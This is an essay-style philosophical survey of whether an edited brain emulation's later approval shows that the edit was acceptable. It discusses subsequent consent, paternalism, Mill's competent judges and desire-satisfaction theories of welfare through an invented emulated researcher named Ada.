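# Whether an edited brain emulation's approval shows that the edit was acceptable

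## Brain emulations, edits to them, and what approval afterwards could show

A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer model that copies the structure of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its mind. Nobody has made one of a human being. Philosophers and some neuroscientists discuss the possibility partly because a mind running as software could be changed in ways that no surgeon or psychiatrist can change a living brain. An operator could alter the simulated neurons so that the person thinks faster or tires less easily, and then ask the altered person whether the change was a good idea. The person may well say yes, but the alteration may also have caused that approval, and philosophers disagree about how much the approval shows.

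### How far the work has come

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would either find the stored memory or report that it had none. A statement of approval is also an output, so a simulation of a contented patient could print "I'm glad you did it" without any of the internal causes that would lead the patient to say it.

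To build an emulation, researchers record the activity of neurons in the living animal. They then preserve the brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and trace its connections under an electron microscope, a process that destroys it. Finally, they fit a computer model to the recordings and the wiring map. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

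A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. Supercomputers have run networks of 86 billion simplified neurons. In one such project, the builders had to estimate the wiring from scans made up of three-millimetre cubes, and the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

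Claims to have done more have not held up. In March 2026 the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) put the accuracy of its behaviour at 91%. In the company's video a virtual fly walks about, grooms itself and eats. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only switched on a few command neurons, while ready-made controllers in the virtual body produced the walking and grooming. A short script of rules in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, makes the same complaint in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It judges an emulation by whether its internal activity matches that of the living brain, and says an upload should also carry one individual's memories.

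The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a planned AI model of the human brain that a Stanford University team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This "digital twin" is further from an emulation than its name suggests, because scans of that kind cannot pick out single neurons and a model that pools data from many people does not copy any one person's brain.

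Emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI may shorten the wait by automating part of the research.

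### Why anyone would edit an emulation

Some reasons for building emulations are also reasons for changing them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clinicians would like to test psychiatric and neurological treatments on emulated brains before using them on people. Enhancement has also long been part of the idea. In their influential roadmap, *Whole brain emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation as potentially a radical form of human enhancement, and expected large economic effects from minds that anyone could copy.

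Edits, here meaning deliberate changes to the simulated brain meant to enhance it, are attractive largely because emulations can be copied. Bradley and Saad observe that emulations would cost far more to develop than to run, so their owners would profit by running many. An improvement to one mind then carries over to every copy made from it. If one edit gives a researcher two more good hours a day and a laboratory runs a thousand copies, the laboratory gains two thousand hours a day. There is also a less commercial motive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope that emulations could supply a great deal of trusted human thinking while advanced AI arrives. Faster and steadier minds would help with that, but an edit that altered what the trusted person cared about would undermine the reason for trusting the emulation.

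The first overview of the ethics was Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Much of it concerns animals, whose emulations have an uncertain moral status, and Sandberg proposed judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with that of a real one. The paper then discusses making and using human emulations. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, a report on Sandberg's views, describes some worries specific to software people. They might have no privacy, others could copy, erase or edit them, and they might need a right to run at the same speed as the society around them.

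### What makes an edit unlike a treatment

If a psychiatric patient takes a drug and is later glad of it, nobody can find out what the same patient would have said without it. The operator of a brain emulation can copy it, edit one copy, and keep the other running unedited, which allows some tests that are impossible in medicine.

The operator can also pause the emulation. Doctors often justify treating people against their will by saying the case is urgent, because the patient may die before anyone can settle what they would have wanted. A paused emulation does not get worse, so an editor who goes ahead without asking has usually chosen not to ask.

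Saved states make an edit reversible, which few brain operations are. But restoring the old state erases whatever the edited mind has since learned and come to care about. If the edited mind objects, the restoration looks much like a second edit without consent.

And the editor chooses the point of intervention. A drug goes wherever the blood takes it, while an edit can change one set of connections and leave the rest alone. In principle that set could include whatever makes the person satisfied with the edit. Precision about the place does not bring precision about the effect, however. Neuroscientists cannot yet read the function of a circuit off its wiring, and small differences can travel. When MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology and its partners compared male and female flies, they found that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain were peculiar to males or differed between the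 sexes, but that 12% showed differences in wiring. They trace distinct male and female responses to the same stimulus to these circuits. Evolution made those differences and no engineer did, so the comparison is loose. It still gives some reason to expect that an edit aimed at attention would touch other things. (Bradley and Saad have their own invented emulation, Emma, whose owners copy her, roll her back and adjust her values until they suit the company.)

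### Ada

A single invented case can illustrate all the arguments. Ada is a brain emulation who works as a researcher. The scan destroyed her biological brain, as present methods would, so she lives only as software. She arranges her work around evening calls with her husband and two daughters. The laboratory that runs her wants her to concentrate better. Ada has said explicitly that she would refuse any edit that weakened her attachment to her family.

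The laboratory makes an edit that does exactly that. Ada can now hold a problem in her head for nine hours at a stretch. She calls home about once a month, and when she does she is kind and slightly bored. Some months later a colleague asks about the edit, and she says she is glad of it. She remembers refusing and can explain why, but she now thinks she was wrong.

The "earlier self" is Ada before the edit, with the preferences she had then, and the "edited self" is Ada afterwards. Her "approval", or "endorsement", is the edited self's considered judgement that she is glad of the edit, which is more than a good mood. To keep the case hard, we assume that she is sincere, that her memory and reasoning are sound, and that nobody at the laboratory tampered directly with her opinion of the edit, which changed because her attachments did. We leave open whether the laboratory foresaw the downside,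 because that affects how much blame it deserves much more than what her approval shows.

The case also assumes that software can have a mind whose wishes matter, which many people deny. If they are right, the edit wrongs no one and the question does not arise. The case does not depend on whether Ada is the same person as the woman whose brain was scanned, because both the refusal and the approval come from the emulation.

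### Permission, evidence and welfare

Suppose someone on the laboratory's ethics board hears that Ada is glad and says, "That settles it." The remark could mean at least three things.

Ada's approval could mean that she has given permission. Consent changes what other people may do. For example, an operation is an assault if the patient has not consented to it. If Ada's approval works this way, it cancels the wrong the laboratory did when it overrode her refusal, but it would have to do so retroactively. Philosophers use the term "subsequent consent" for consent given after the act it is supposed to permit.

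Or the board member could mean that Ada's gladness is evidence that the edit was good, as a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would be glad if the edit was good, divided by the probability that she would be glad if it was bad. Suppose the edited Ada would be glad nine times out of ten if the edit was good for her, and three times out of ten if it was bad. The ratio is then three, and a board member who started at even odds should now think it 75% likely that the edit was good. If she would be glad nine times out of ten either way, the ratio is one, and her gladness should not change anyone's estimate.

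The last possibility is that Ada's approval makes the edit good for her. On some theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that it fits their wishes. Ada's life now fits hers, because she wants long days of work with few interruptions and has them. On such a theory, her approval is part of the benefit, not just evidence of it.

Whether Ada's approval permits the edit is a separate question from whether it shows that the edit was good for her. Adults can validly consent to things that are bad for them, such as a ruinous loan. So if Ada's approval can make the edit permissible, it can do so whether or not the edit benefited her, and a board deciding whether to offer the edit to others would learn little from it. If instead the edit was plainly good for Ada, and her approval is excellent evidence of that, the laboratory still acted against the clear refusal of a competent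 adult. A surgeon who does that wrongs the patient even when the operation succeeds, and we would need a further argument to show that the patient's later thanks undo the wrong.

Whether Ada's approval is evidence for the edit is easily confused with whether it is part of her welfare. If a fit between her life and her wishes is good for her, she has that good after the edit. But she also had it before, when she wanted her family close and they were close. The fit afterwards shows that her new life is good in one respect, but not whether the edit improved her life. The laboratory could have produced the same fit by making her want only to sort old invoices and then giving her invoices. Her approval could therefore be a real part of her welfare and still be nearly useless as a sign that the edit was good by any other standard.

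It can go the other way as well. Suppose that what makes a life good is knowledge, friendship and the like, whatever the person thinks of them. Then being glad of the edit adds nothing to Ada's welfare. It might still be evidence about it, since she is well placed to notice that her work has improved. (She may be badly placed to notice what she has lost.)

Ada's words and her thoughts also matter in different ways. On the usual view, she has to express permission in order to give it. If she is glad of the edit and tells nobody, she has not permitted it and the laboratory has no evidence from her, but her life still fits her wishes. If she says she is glad, but only because she fears that the laboratory will otherwise restore her earlier state, her statement does not give permission, provide evidence about the edit or make her life fit her wishes.

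### The main views

One view is that later consent can permit an edit, at least under certain conditions. Another is that the edited self is the best judge of her own life, since she has to live it and only she knows it from the inside. The opposing view is that her approval cannot vindicate the edit, because the edit changed the person who is judging it. Defenders of this view can compare Ada's contentment to an adaptive preference, which is a preference that is suspect because a person's circumstances shaped it.

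Others hold that approval counts if it was formed in the right way, but they disagree about what that requires. On a structural account of autonomy, a desire is a person's own if it fits her present higher-order attitudes (her attitudes towards her own desires), wherever it came from. On a historical account, whether the desire is her own depends partly on how she came to have it. The edited Ada wants to work all day and is pleased to be someone who wants that, so she may well pass the structural test, but the historical test is harder for her to pass.

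If the earlier Ada refused the edit and the edited Ada approves of it, we also have to ask which of them should decide. This is hardest to answer if the edit was a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she values. In that case, the earlier Ada refused without knowing what she was refusing, and the edited Ada approves by standards that the edit gave her.

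No brain emulation exists that anyone could ask about an edit, so the nearest evidence comes from psychiatric patients treated under compulsion and from people whose wishes changed while they were receiving brain stimulation.

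## The view that later consent can permit an edit

The simplest reading of the board member's "That settles it" is that Ada has now given her permission. The obvious objection is that she gave it too late. Some philosophers nevertheless think later consent can permit an act as earlier consent can, and most of them came to this idea through paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defines the term, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's own good. The stock examples involve children at the dinner table and pedestrians on unsafe bridges.

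### The parent's wager

In *Paternalism and Consent*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak describes a four-year-old, Billy, who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream. His father starts withholding the ice cream until Billy finishes the vegetables, and Billy protests. Almost everyone thinks the father may do this. Dworkin argued that the father is making "a wager" that Billy will later recognize the rule was wise. For Dworkin, whether the father may impose the rule depends on what Billy will come to welcome, which he called "future-oriented consent".

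He meant this as a limit on parents. A father who has to expect the grown Billy's agreement can insist on vegetables, but probably not on a career in the family firm. The wager also leaves the verdict with the person who suffered the interference, and liberals like that. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, adds that it could help with research on emergency patients who are in no state to agree. Researchers must otherwise appeal to the patient's own good, or guess what she would have said. (Psychiatry has a cousin of the idea in the "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment.)

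Dworkin gave the thought a few sentences and applied it only to children.

### Carter's conditions

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended it to adults. She defined a paternalistic act as a coercive interference with "an action or state" of a person, done mainly for that person's welfare. The word "state" is broad enough to cover an edit to a simulated brain. But if the laboratory edited Ada mainly to get more research out of her, the edit was not paternalistic in this sense, and its defenders need a more general account of later consent. Paternalistic acts seem to violate a right to non-interference. Carter answered that people can give up this right by consenting, even after the event.

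*Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer 1979), an early reply to Carter, quotes her conditions for consent. The subject may consent explicitly beforehand. Failing that, she may consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed to consent if asked or given relevant information. This last option is generous, since it covers people who never consent. If a stranger drags a pedestrian off a bridge, the pedestrian may be furious, but he meets the condition if he would consent on learning that the planks were rotten, even if he never learns this.

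On these conditions alone, the laboratory has Ada's permission as soon as she says "I consent", but so would someone who had brainwashed her. Carter herself used brainwashing as an example of how such consent can go wrong, and she added a restriction to exclude it. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, the restriction is that the interference must not itself cause the consent. Nobody may brainwash Ada, hide relevant facts from her, or "distort" what she wants or believes in order to get her agreement.

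We cannot take "cause" literally. The pedestrian consents because the stranger pulled him back and he lived to see the bridge collapse, and Carter clearly wants his consent to count. The restriction must therefore depend on "distort", and perhaps on "in order to". The laboratory weakened Ada's love for her family to get nine-hour working days, and her approval was a by-product. If Carter's restriction applies only to interferers who aim to produce consent, it does not rule out Ada's.

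But it would be odd for so much to depend on the laboratory's motive. A waiver is supposed to express Ada's will, and the edit changed her will by the same amount whatever the motive. The more sensible version of the restriction excludes consent that comes from desires the interference has distorted, whether intentionally or not. Ada's consent then fails unless someone can show that the edit changed her desires without distorting them.

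Carter also listed signs for estimating how likely a person is to consent after an interference. Later consent is more likely if the act fits her permanent aims and preferences, and if she is temporarily incompetent or lacks information that she would acquire in the normal course of events. The interferer should also consider the size of the benefit, whether any harm is irreversible, and whether some convention covers the case. Before the edit, Ada was competent, and her family was her most settled aim. Anyone using the first two signs would have predicted that she would object afterwards too. That prediction would have been wrong, because the edit changed the aims it was based on. Carter's list assumes that a person's values stay the same while someone interferes with her.

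### Rights, gratitude and a runaway wife

Van De Veer's main objection was that a person keeps a waivable right until she waives it. If the laboratory edited Ada in March and she consented in September, she still had the right in March, and the laboratory infringed it then. In words that Chwang quotes, Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how a later act could remove the earlier right, and he wondered whether the theory needed causes that run backwards in time.

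Tziporah Kasachkoff, in a 1994 article on whether gratitude can make paternalism acceptable, objected that being thankful for an act is different from having permitted it. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats and endorses one of her examples. If you steal my property and I later approve, you still stole it, and I cannot turn the theft into a loan. Kasachkoff also objected that the wager on later approval has no moral content of its own. It would justify any interference, provided that the subject ended up glad and nobody had engineered the gladness.

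Husak uses a divorce to make the same distinction. He imagines that his wife leaves him for another man, which breaks his heart, and that the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation. He then marries someone he adores even more, and comes to think that he never really loved his first wife. He would agree that she did him a favour, but she could hardly argue in court that he had therefore consented.

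This seems right, and it refutes the simplest version of the board member's remark. Ada is glad of the edit, and Husak could also say he is glad of his divorce.

Husak also thinks the wager is useless to the person who has to act. Billy's father wants to know what to do at dinner tonight, and Dworkin can only tell him to wait some years and ask Billy. Billy may change his mind several times, or grow up stubborn or stupid. If he dies at five, before he can consent, nobody will conclude that his father wronged him over the ice cream. Husak would drop consent altogether and ask whether the interference was reasonable. It is most clearly reasonable when it is slight, aims at something plainly valuable, is likely to work, and comes from someone with a special responsibility for a person who is badly placed to decide. This test doesn't help the laboratory, because the edit was a large intrusion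 on a competent adult and the laboratory didn't have a parent's responsibility for her.

### Chwang's proposal: consent as not minding

Chwang considered the idea "dead in the water" by 2009 and set out to revive it. He begins by agreeing that gratitude is not consent. Suppose a poisonous scorpion crawls into your bag, and a prankster throws the bag into a river before either of you knows about the scorpion. You can be glad of the outcome and still ask the prankster to pay for the bag. You can also consent without being glad, as when you agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant but would rather go to yours.

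Chwang thinks that consenting to an act involves not minding it. A person who does not mind an act gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation for it, though she may still wish it had not happened. She must have considered the act, because having no attitude toward it is different from not minding it. Chwang gives a real example in which a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no desire for the citation, but he did not mind it and said so.

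He argues that if this attitude gives consent its force beforehand, it can also do so afterwards, since there is nothing mysterious about deciding on Thursday that you do not mind what someone did on Monday.

Under this proposal, the laboratory needs Ada's later consent, which is different from her approval. If she says, "I'm glad you did it, but you had no right to, and I want compensation," then on Chwang's account she has approved of the edit without consenting to it. If she says, "I rather wish you hadn't, but let's forget it," she has consented without approving. An ethics board that recorded only how pleased she was would not know whether she had consented.

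It is less clear that Chwang has answered Van De Veer. If Ada gives up a claim to compensation, she presumably had one, and she had it because the laboratory wronged her. Forgiving a debt does not change the fact that someone owed it. Chwang wonders whether "forgiveness" might be the right word for later consent. If it is, his critics can accept his account of the attitude and still deny that it makes the original act permissible.

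Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, uses the example of a nose operation to argue against Chwang's view. A patient agrees to surgery to restore the function of his broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose and has no wish to press charges. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In a second version, the patient wakes up upset, though not upset enough to take action, and after a few years he stops minding. Chwang's view would imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible.

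Sun is writing about high-stakes consent to what others do to our bodies, and the graduate student's footnote involves neither high stakes nor anyone's body. The patient had also refused, whereas nobody had told the student not to cite the draft. Later consent is most believable when the person giving or withholding it had said nothing beforehand, which was not true of Ada.

### Bad luck and changes of mind

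In his broader argument from parity, Chwang tries to show that each objection to later consent either applies equally to prior consent or applies to neither. Everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, so no such objection can rule out later consent in principle. For example, people remember their schooldays too fondly, which may make them too ready to consent afterwards. But people are also too optimistic about the future, and agree to things without considering the drawbacks. Both biases are reasons to distrust uninformed consent, whenever it is given.

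Chwang answers the objection about bad luck in the same way. Van De Veer had pointed out that lightning or a car may kill the subject before she can consent, so whether the interference was moral would depend on chance. Chwang replies that we can judge an act either by the facts or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, and someone tricks the surgeon into believing that she agreed. If we judge by the facts, the surgeon operated without consent through bad luck, so the morality of relying on prior consent also depends on chance. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, but neither did a rescuer who reasonably expected consent from a person whom lightning then killed. Chwang says the objection only seems to work if we judge prior consent by expectations and later consent by the facts.

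That is a fair reply to the charge about luck, but it overlooks that prior consent gives others a decision to find out about before they act. The tricked surgeon is mistaken about a decision the patient has already made, and a more careful surgeon could have found out what it was. When the laboratory edits Ada, she has not yet made the later decision. Gunderson argues that a right such as the right to refuse treatment protects its holder because she controls it, so others must not act until she permits it. If they could act first and see later whether she minded, the right would offer her "scant protection". *Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) defends the view that a person who acts without recognising that consent has been given violates a duty, even if it has been given. If that is correct, later consent always comes too late, because nobody can recognise it at the time of the act. Chwang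 could answer that a good forecaster recognises the coming consent. But a forecast that Ada will say yes is a poor substitute for what she has said, particularly when she has said no. Phipps-Morgan makes a similar point against Carter, arguing that we can be surer of a person's present choice than of any prediction about her, because she can tell us what she chooses.

Chwang's best case is John Stuart Mill's pedestrian, who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. An official may seize him, and Chwang thinks later consent explains why. But the official is also saving the man's life. Pope (2005) argues in *Monstrous Impersonation* that consent-based defences of overriding people's voluntary choices are either incoherent or morally weak, and that even the best of them ultimately rest on benefiting the person. We can test whether the bridge case also rests on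 the benefit by removing it. Suppose a stranger drags a man off a safe bridge for no good reason, and the man later says he doesn't mind. Most of us would think the man was gracious about it, but few would say the stranger had been entitled to drag him away.

Emulation would nearly remove the problem of luck, because the laboratory could copy Ada, edit the copy and ask the copy whether she minds. It would then know almost for certain what Ada would say after the same edit. But the copy would be a person too, and by editing her against her wishes the laboratory would already have committed the same offence against her. Another problem is that the prediction would be so reliable because the edit itself produces the answer.

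### Mind control

Chwang imagines a mad scientist who accosts bystanders and brainwashes them into consenting afterwards to whatever the scientist has done to them. Cult members do something similar when they raise their children. So do ordinary parents, who restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children later judge the restrictions. Anyone who thinks later consent can make an act permissible has to explain why it fails to do so for the scientist and the cult but not for the parents.

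Bystanders who would have refused and now agree have changed their minds, as people also do before an intervention. A patient may say no while sober on Monday and yes while drunk on Tuesday, and the surgeon has to decide which answer counts. Kasachkoff asked how many such reversals a believer in later consent would allow, and Chwang replies that everybody needs some rule for them. Joel Feinberg's rule was to follow the person's most voluntary decision, with earlier decisions perhaps taking precedence in a tie. Chwang doubts that any simple rule will do. He describes a creature that has always enjoyed wearing its red hat and then, in the only five lucid minutes of its life, decides that the hat is demeaning and forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again. He has no firm view about this case, but he is sure that any acceptable rule must rank the opinion a person held before brainwashing above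 the one she holds after it.

Ranking opinions does not help with the cult's children, who never had an earlier opinion. For them, Chwang looks at what caused the consent. Brainwashing "short-circuits" a mind by producing consent without using the person's rational processes, whereas the pedestrian on the bridge still has to use his reason to decide whether he minds. The same test applies to prior consent. If I brainwash you today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, the operation is still wrong, but nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless in general.

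Prior consent can also be flawed when no one has brainwashed the person giving it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to surgery because of a view that novels, television, lessons and parents have all pressed on them. The post says we might feel that this consent is "not completely effective", though it expresses what the patient really prefers.

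Chwang's reply seems to me to defend the principle successfully, in the sense that mind control does not show all later consent to be void. But it commits him to the view that whatever invalidates consent given beforehand also invalidates consent given afterwards, and he admits that he has left it "nebulous" which causes invalidate consent.

### Reversing the order for Ada

Suppose that Ada is glad of the edit and also signs a statement that she does not mind it and wants no compensation. She has then done everything Chwang requires of her. The remaining question is whether her consent is invalid because of how the edit produced it.

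The laboratory can truthfully say that it did not bypass Ada's reasoning. Her reasoning and memory are sound, she can explain why she once refused, and she reached her present view by thinking about it. But the edit changed what she cares about, and she reasoned from those changed values.

We can use parity to test this defence by moving the consent earlier. In a two-step version of the case, the laboratory weakens Ada's attachment to her family on Monday, without telling her, and changes nothing else. On Tuesday it explains that it would like to improve her concentration, that this will leave her little time for her husband and daughters, and that she is free to refuse. She thinks it over calmly, with all the facts in front of her, and agrees. I doubt that many people would accept her permission, because the laboratory removed her reason for refusing before it asked. If her consent is void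 when she gives it between the two steps, then by parity it is also void when she gives it after a single edit that makes both changes.

A defender could argue that Tuesday's consent is valid. People can give valid consent based on values that someone wrongly instilled in them. For example, a woman who grew up in a cult can validly agree to have a tooth out. But the dentist had no part in her upbringing, whereas the laboratory is relying on a change it made itself. Even if Tuesday's consent is valid, it covers only what the laboratory did on Tuesday. Monday's change, which Ada had expressly refused, is still without permission.

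We also cannot easily say that her consent is valid for the nine hours of concentration but not for the loss of closeness. Her view that the hours are worth having depends on what she thinks the evenings at home were worth, and the edit changed that.

Chwang's treatment of rape creates a second difficulty for the laboratory. He considers a Don Juan who ignores his partners' refusals because he has good reason to believe that they always change their attitude afterwards. Chwang first suggests that we may be confusing consent with gratitude, and that if the woman truly did not mind afterwards, Don Juan's act was arguably permitted. That is hard to accept, and he does not rest his case on it. He grants for the sake of argument that Don Juan acts wrongly, and explains this by a special rule that when something so intimate is at stake, a refusal often outweighs consent given at another time. He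 says we need this rule anyway, because it is also rape if a woman agreed yesterday but refuses now and the man goes ahead. The rule does not protect refusals in less intimate matters, such as a deal to sell a record collection for $50.

Whom Ada loves is surely closer to the intimate case than to the record collection. If so, her refusal outweighs her later consent under Chwang's own rule, and we don't need to settle anything about mind control to reach that conclusion.

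Later consent may still permit some edits. Suppose that Ada has never said anything about fatigue, and a technician who is repairing her simulation adjusts the part that makes her tired after lunch. She notices, asks about it, and says that she doesn't mind. If the adjustment left her values and judgement alone, she is consenting with the same faculties that she would have used beforehand, and parity gives us no reason to dismiss what she says. Her case is then much like the graduate student's. But edits may have effects beyond their target, and Ada cannot rule that out by reflection, because the edit may have changed the faculties she reflects with. The technician could also have paused her and asked first, so even though she didn't mind, there was no need to risk that she would.

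Edits that slightly shift a person's values fall between the two cases. If consent can be partly effective, as Blog of the APA suggests, a slight shift might weaken a waiver without cancelling it. No one in this debate has said how to measure how much it weakens the waiver.

Ada's present wishes may also matter for what happens next, even if they cannot retroactively permit the edit. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* makes a parallel point that the pedestrian's later condemnation of his rescuer does not make the rescue wrong, but would make any further interference wrong. Sun reports a similar thought from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who imagines "Subtle Sirens" whose song leaves sailors calm and rational, but with a permanent wish to give up their old goals and spend their lives listening. Dougherty thinks that a crew who kept such an Odysseus tied to the mast would be holding a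 rational man against his will. That may be right, and it may mean that the laboratory cannot simply restore the old Ada against the new one's wishes, but it does not justify what the Sirens did.

### People who never had the chance to refuse

Parents who alter an embryo's genes cannot ask the embryo for consent, so some writers have considered what the resulting person would say. Gunderson thinks both sides are confused in the debate over consent to germ-line engineering, which makes genetic changes that later generations inherit. Critics object that those generations have not consented, and the natural reply is that they may well consent once they exist.

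People who do not exist yet cannot give or withhold consent. Their later approval cannot replace it, because consent must come before an act to control what others may do. Gunderson concludes that the right not to be treated without consent does not apply to future people. If it did, preventing a child from being born with Tay-Sachs disease, a devastating genetic illness, would be wrong merely because the child had not agreed. We are also bad at predicting what later generations will approve of. Jürgen Habermas observed that even a better memory could be a curse to someone with things to forget.

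The laboratory cannot use this argument, because Ada existed before the edit, could consent, and refused. The argument would also fail if the laboratory edited a brain scan before running it for the first time, even though no emulation would exist yet to object. Unlike an embryo, the scan records someone with settled wishes, whom the laboratory could have asked before making the scan.

Gunderson proposes judging genetic changes by their effect on moral agency, which includes the ability to notice what matters morally, to respond with feelings such as sympathy, and to act on one's reasons. A change that helped people suppress violent urges would pass. If a change dulled their empathy, that would count against it, however pleased they were with the result. The edited Ada can still reason about right and wrong, and she is kind on the telephone, but to apply Gunderson's test the board would also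 have to find out whether she still notices when one of her daughters is upset.

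## The view that the edited mind is the best judge of its own life

Even if Ada cannot permit the edit after the fact, she may still be the right person to ask whether it was good for her. She has lived both with and without the edit, while nobody on the ethics board has worked on one problem for nine hours without tiring or experienced her marriage. If she says her life is better now, people who contradict her should be able to explain how they know she is wrong.

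### Judges who have known both conditions

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He believed that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that the people to judge between two pleasures are those who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not just from a sense of duty, that pleasure is the more desirable. A fool who thinks his own life better than Socrates's is not qualified to judge, because he has experienced only his own.

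By this standard, the edited Ada seems better qualified to judge than her earlier self. She remembers the evening calls and has now experienced the long days of work, whereas the earlier Ada refused something she had never tried.

But Mill's judges must still be able to appreciate and enjoy both things, not just remember them, and he thought people could lose that ability. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily from neglect, and said that people often settle for lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy any others. Ada remembers that she loved talking to her daughters, but she cannot now enjoy it as she did. She is like a man who has eaten in many good restaurants but thinks they are overpriced now that he has lost his sense of smell. He is right about any meal he would have there now, but he can no longer enjoy the food as he once did.

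Mill also wanted many judges to agree. The laboratory could run a thousand copies of the edited Ada and get the same verdict from each, but every copy would have the same blind spot.

Edits that only add something do much better on Mill's test. If the laboratory had given Ada the ability to see ultraviolet light and left her other tastes alone, she could compare her old view of a garden with her new one and enjoy both. Her opinion of that edit would deserve a lot of weight.

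### Welfare as getting what one wants

Some philosophers would say that Ada is more than a good source of evidence about her own welfare. They hold a desire-satisfaction theory, on which her welfare consists in how well her life fits her desires, whatever anyone else thinks of those desires. The theory explains why playing in a chess tournament can be good for one person and bad for another. It also implies that the board would be wrong to tell Ada that she would be better off with a life that doesn't appeal to her.

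If her desires change, however, the theory needs a rule for which desires count. *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...* (Heathwood 2024) discusses two versions. On the "concurrentist" version, a person benefits from getting what she wants while she still wants it, so the evening calls were good for Ada before the edit and the long days of work are good for her now. The other version comes from Henry Sidgwick, who described a person's future good as whatever he would desire now if he could foresee and vividly imagine the results of everything he might do. On this version, if Ada would still have preferred her old life on the day before the edit, even after a perfect preview, then the edited life is worse for her, however much she later enjoys it. So a person can believe that welfare consists in satisfied desires and still side with the earlier Ada.

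Ada can also misjudge her own welfare under this theory. She probably knows what she wants, but she can be wrong about whether she has it. If she wants her daughters not to mind the monthly calls, but they do, her life is going worse than she thinks.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Governments face a milder form of the problem when they use nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented without removing any. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, wanted them to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* that the aim is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it.

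The test works well if the nudge serves a wish that the person already had. Sunstein's example is Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets. His doctor sends him reminders by text, and he is glad to get them. The doctor chose a way to reach a goal that Luke had already set.

Other nudges change what people want. Jonathan used to enjoy phoning friends from his car, but a set of vivid warnings put him off, and now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Mary's preference comes entirely from the nudge. She is automatically enrolled in a cheap, basic health plan and likes it, but she would also have liked an expensive, comprehensive plan if she had been enrolled in that one. Sunstein concedes that a policymaker cannot use her approval to decide between the plans. He would look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.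 In *As Judged by Themselves*, L. A. Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with their choices either way.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives an example closer to Ada's case. The government nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. He falls in love with the child and is then delighted that the government interfered. The nudge passes the test, but Pettigrew thinks that result is wrong, because the government steered the man towards a goal he didn't have, knowing that this would give him the goal. The laboratory did the same to Ada, and it also took away her chance to decline, whereas Mary can leave her health plan by filling in a form.

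The natural repair is to require approval both before and after. Ada's edit then fails, since she refused it. Pettigrew shows that even this stricter test lets too much through. Suppose a woman values her childless life at 120 and the prospect of parenthood at 128. If she adopts, her values will shift, so that she rates parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so adoption passes. Yet it takes her from a life she values highly to one she hardly values at all. Pettigrew thinks she would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret. (His argument needs a common scale for what she values at different times, and some philosophers doubt that there is one.)

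The example matters for Ada because "I'm glad you did it" ranks the edited life above the old one by her present standards without showing how much she values either. If an edit dulled all her enthusiasms, but dulled her love of home more than her love of work, she would be sincerely glad of it and not much attached to anything. The board should therefore ask her how much she values her life now, as well as which life she prefers.

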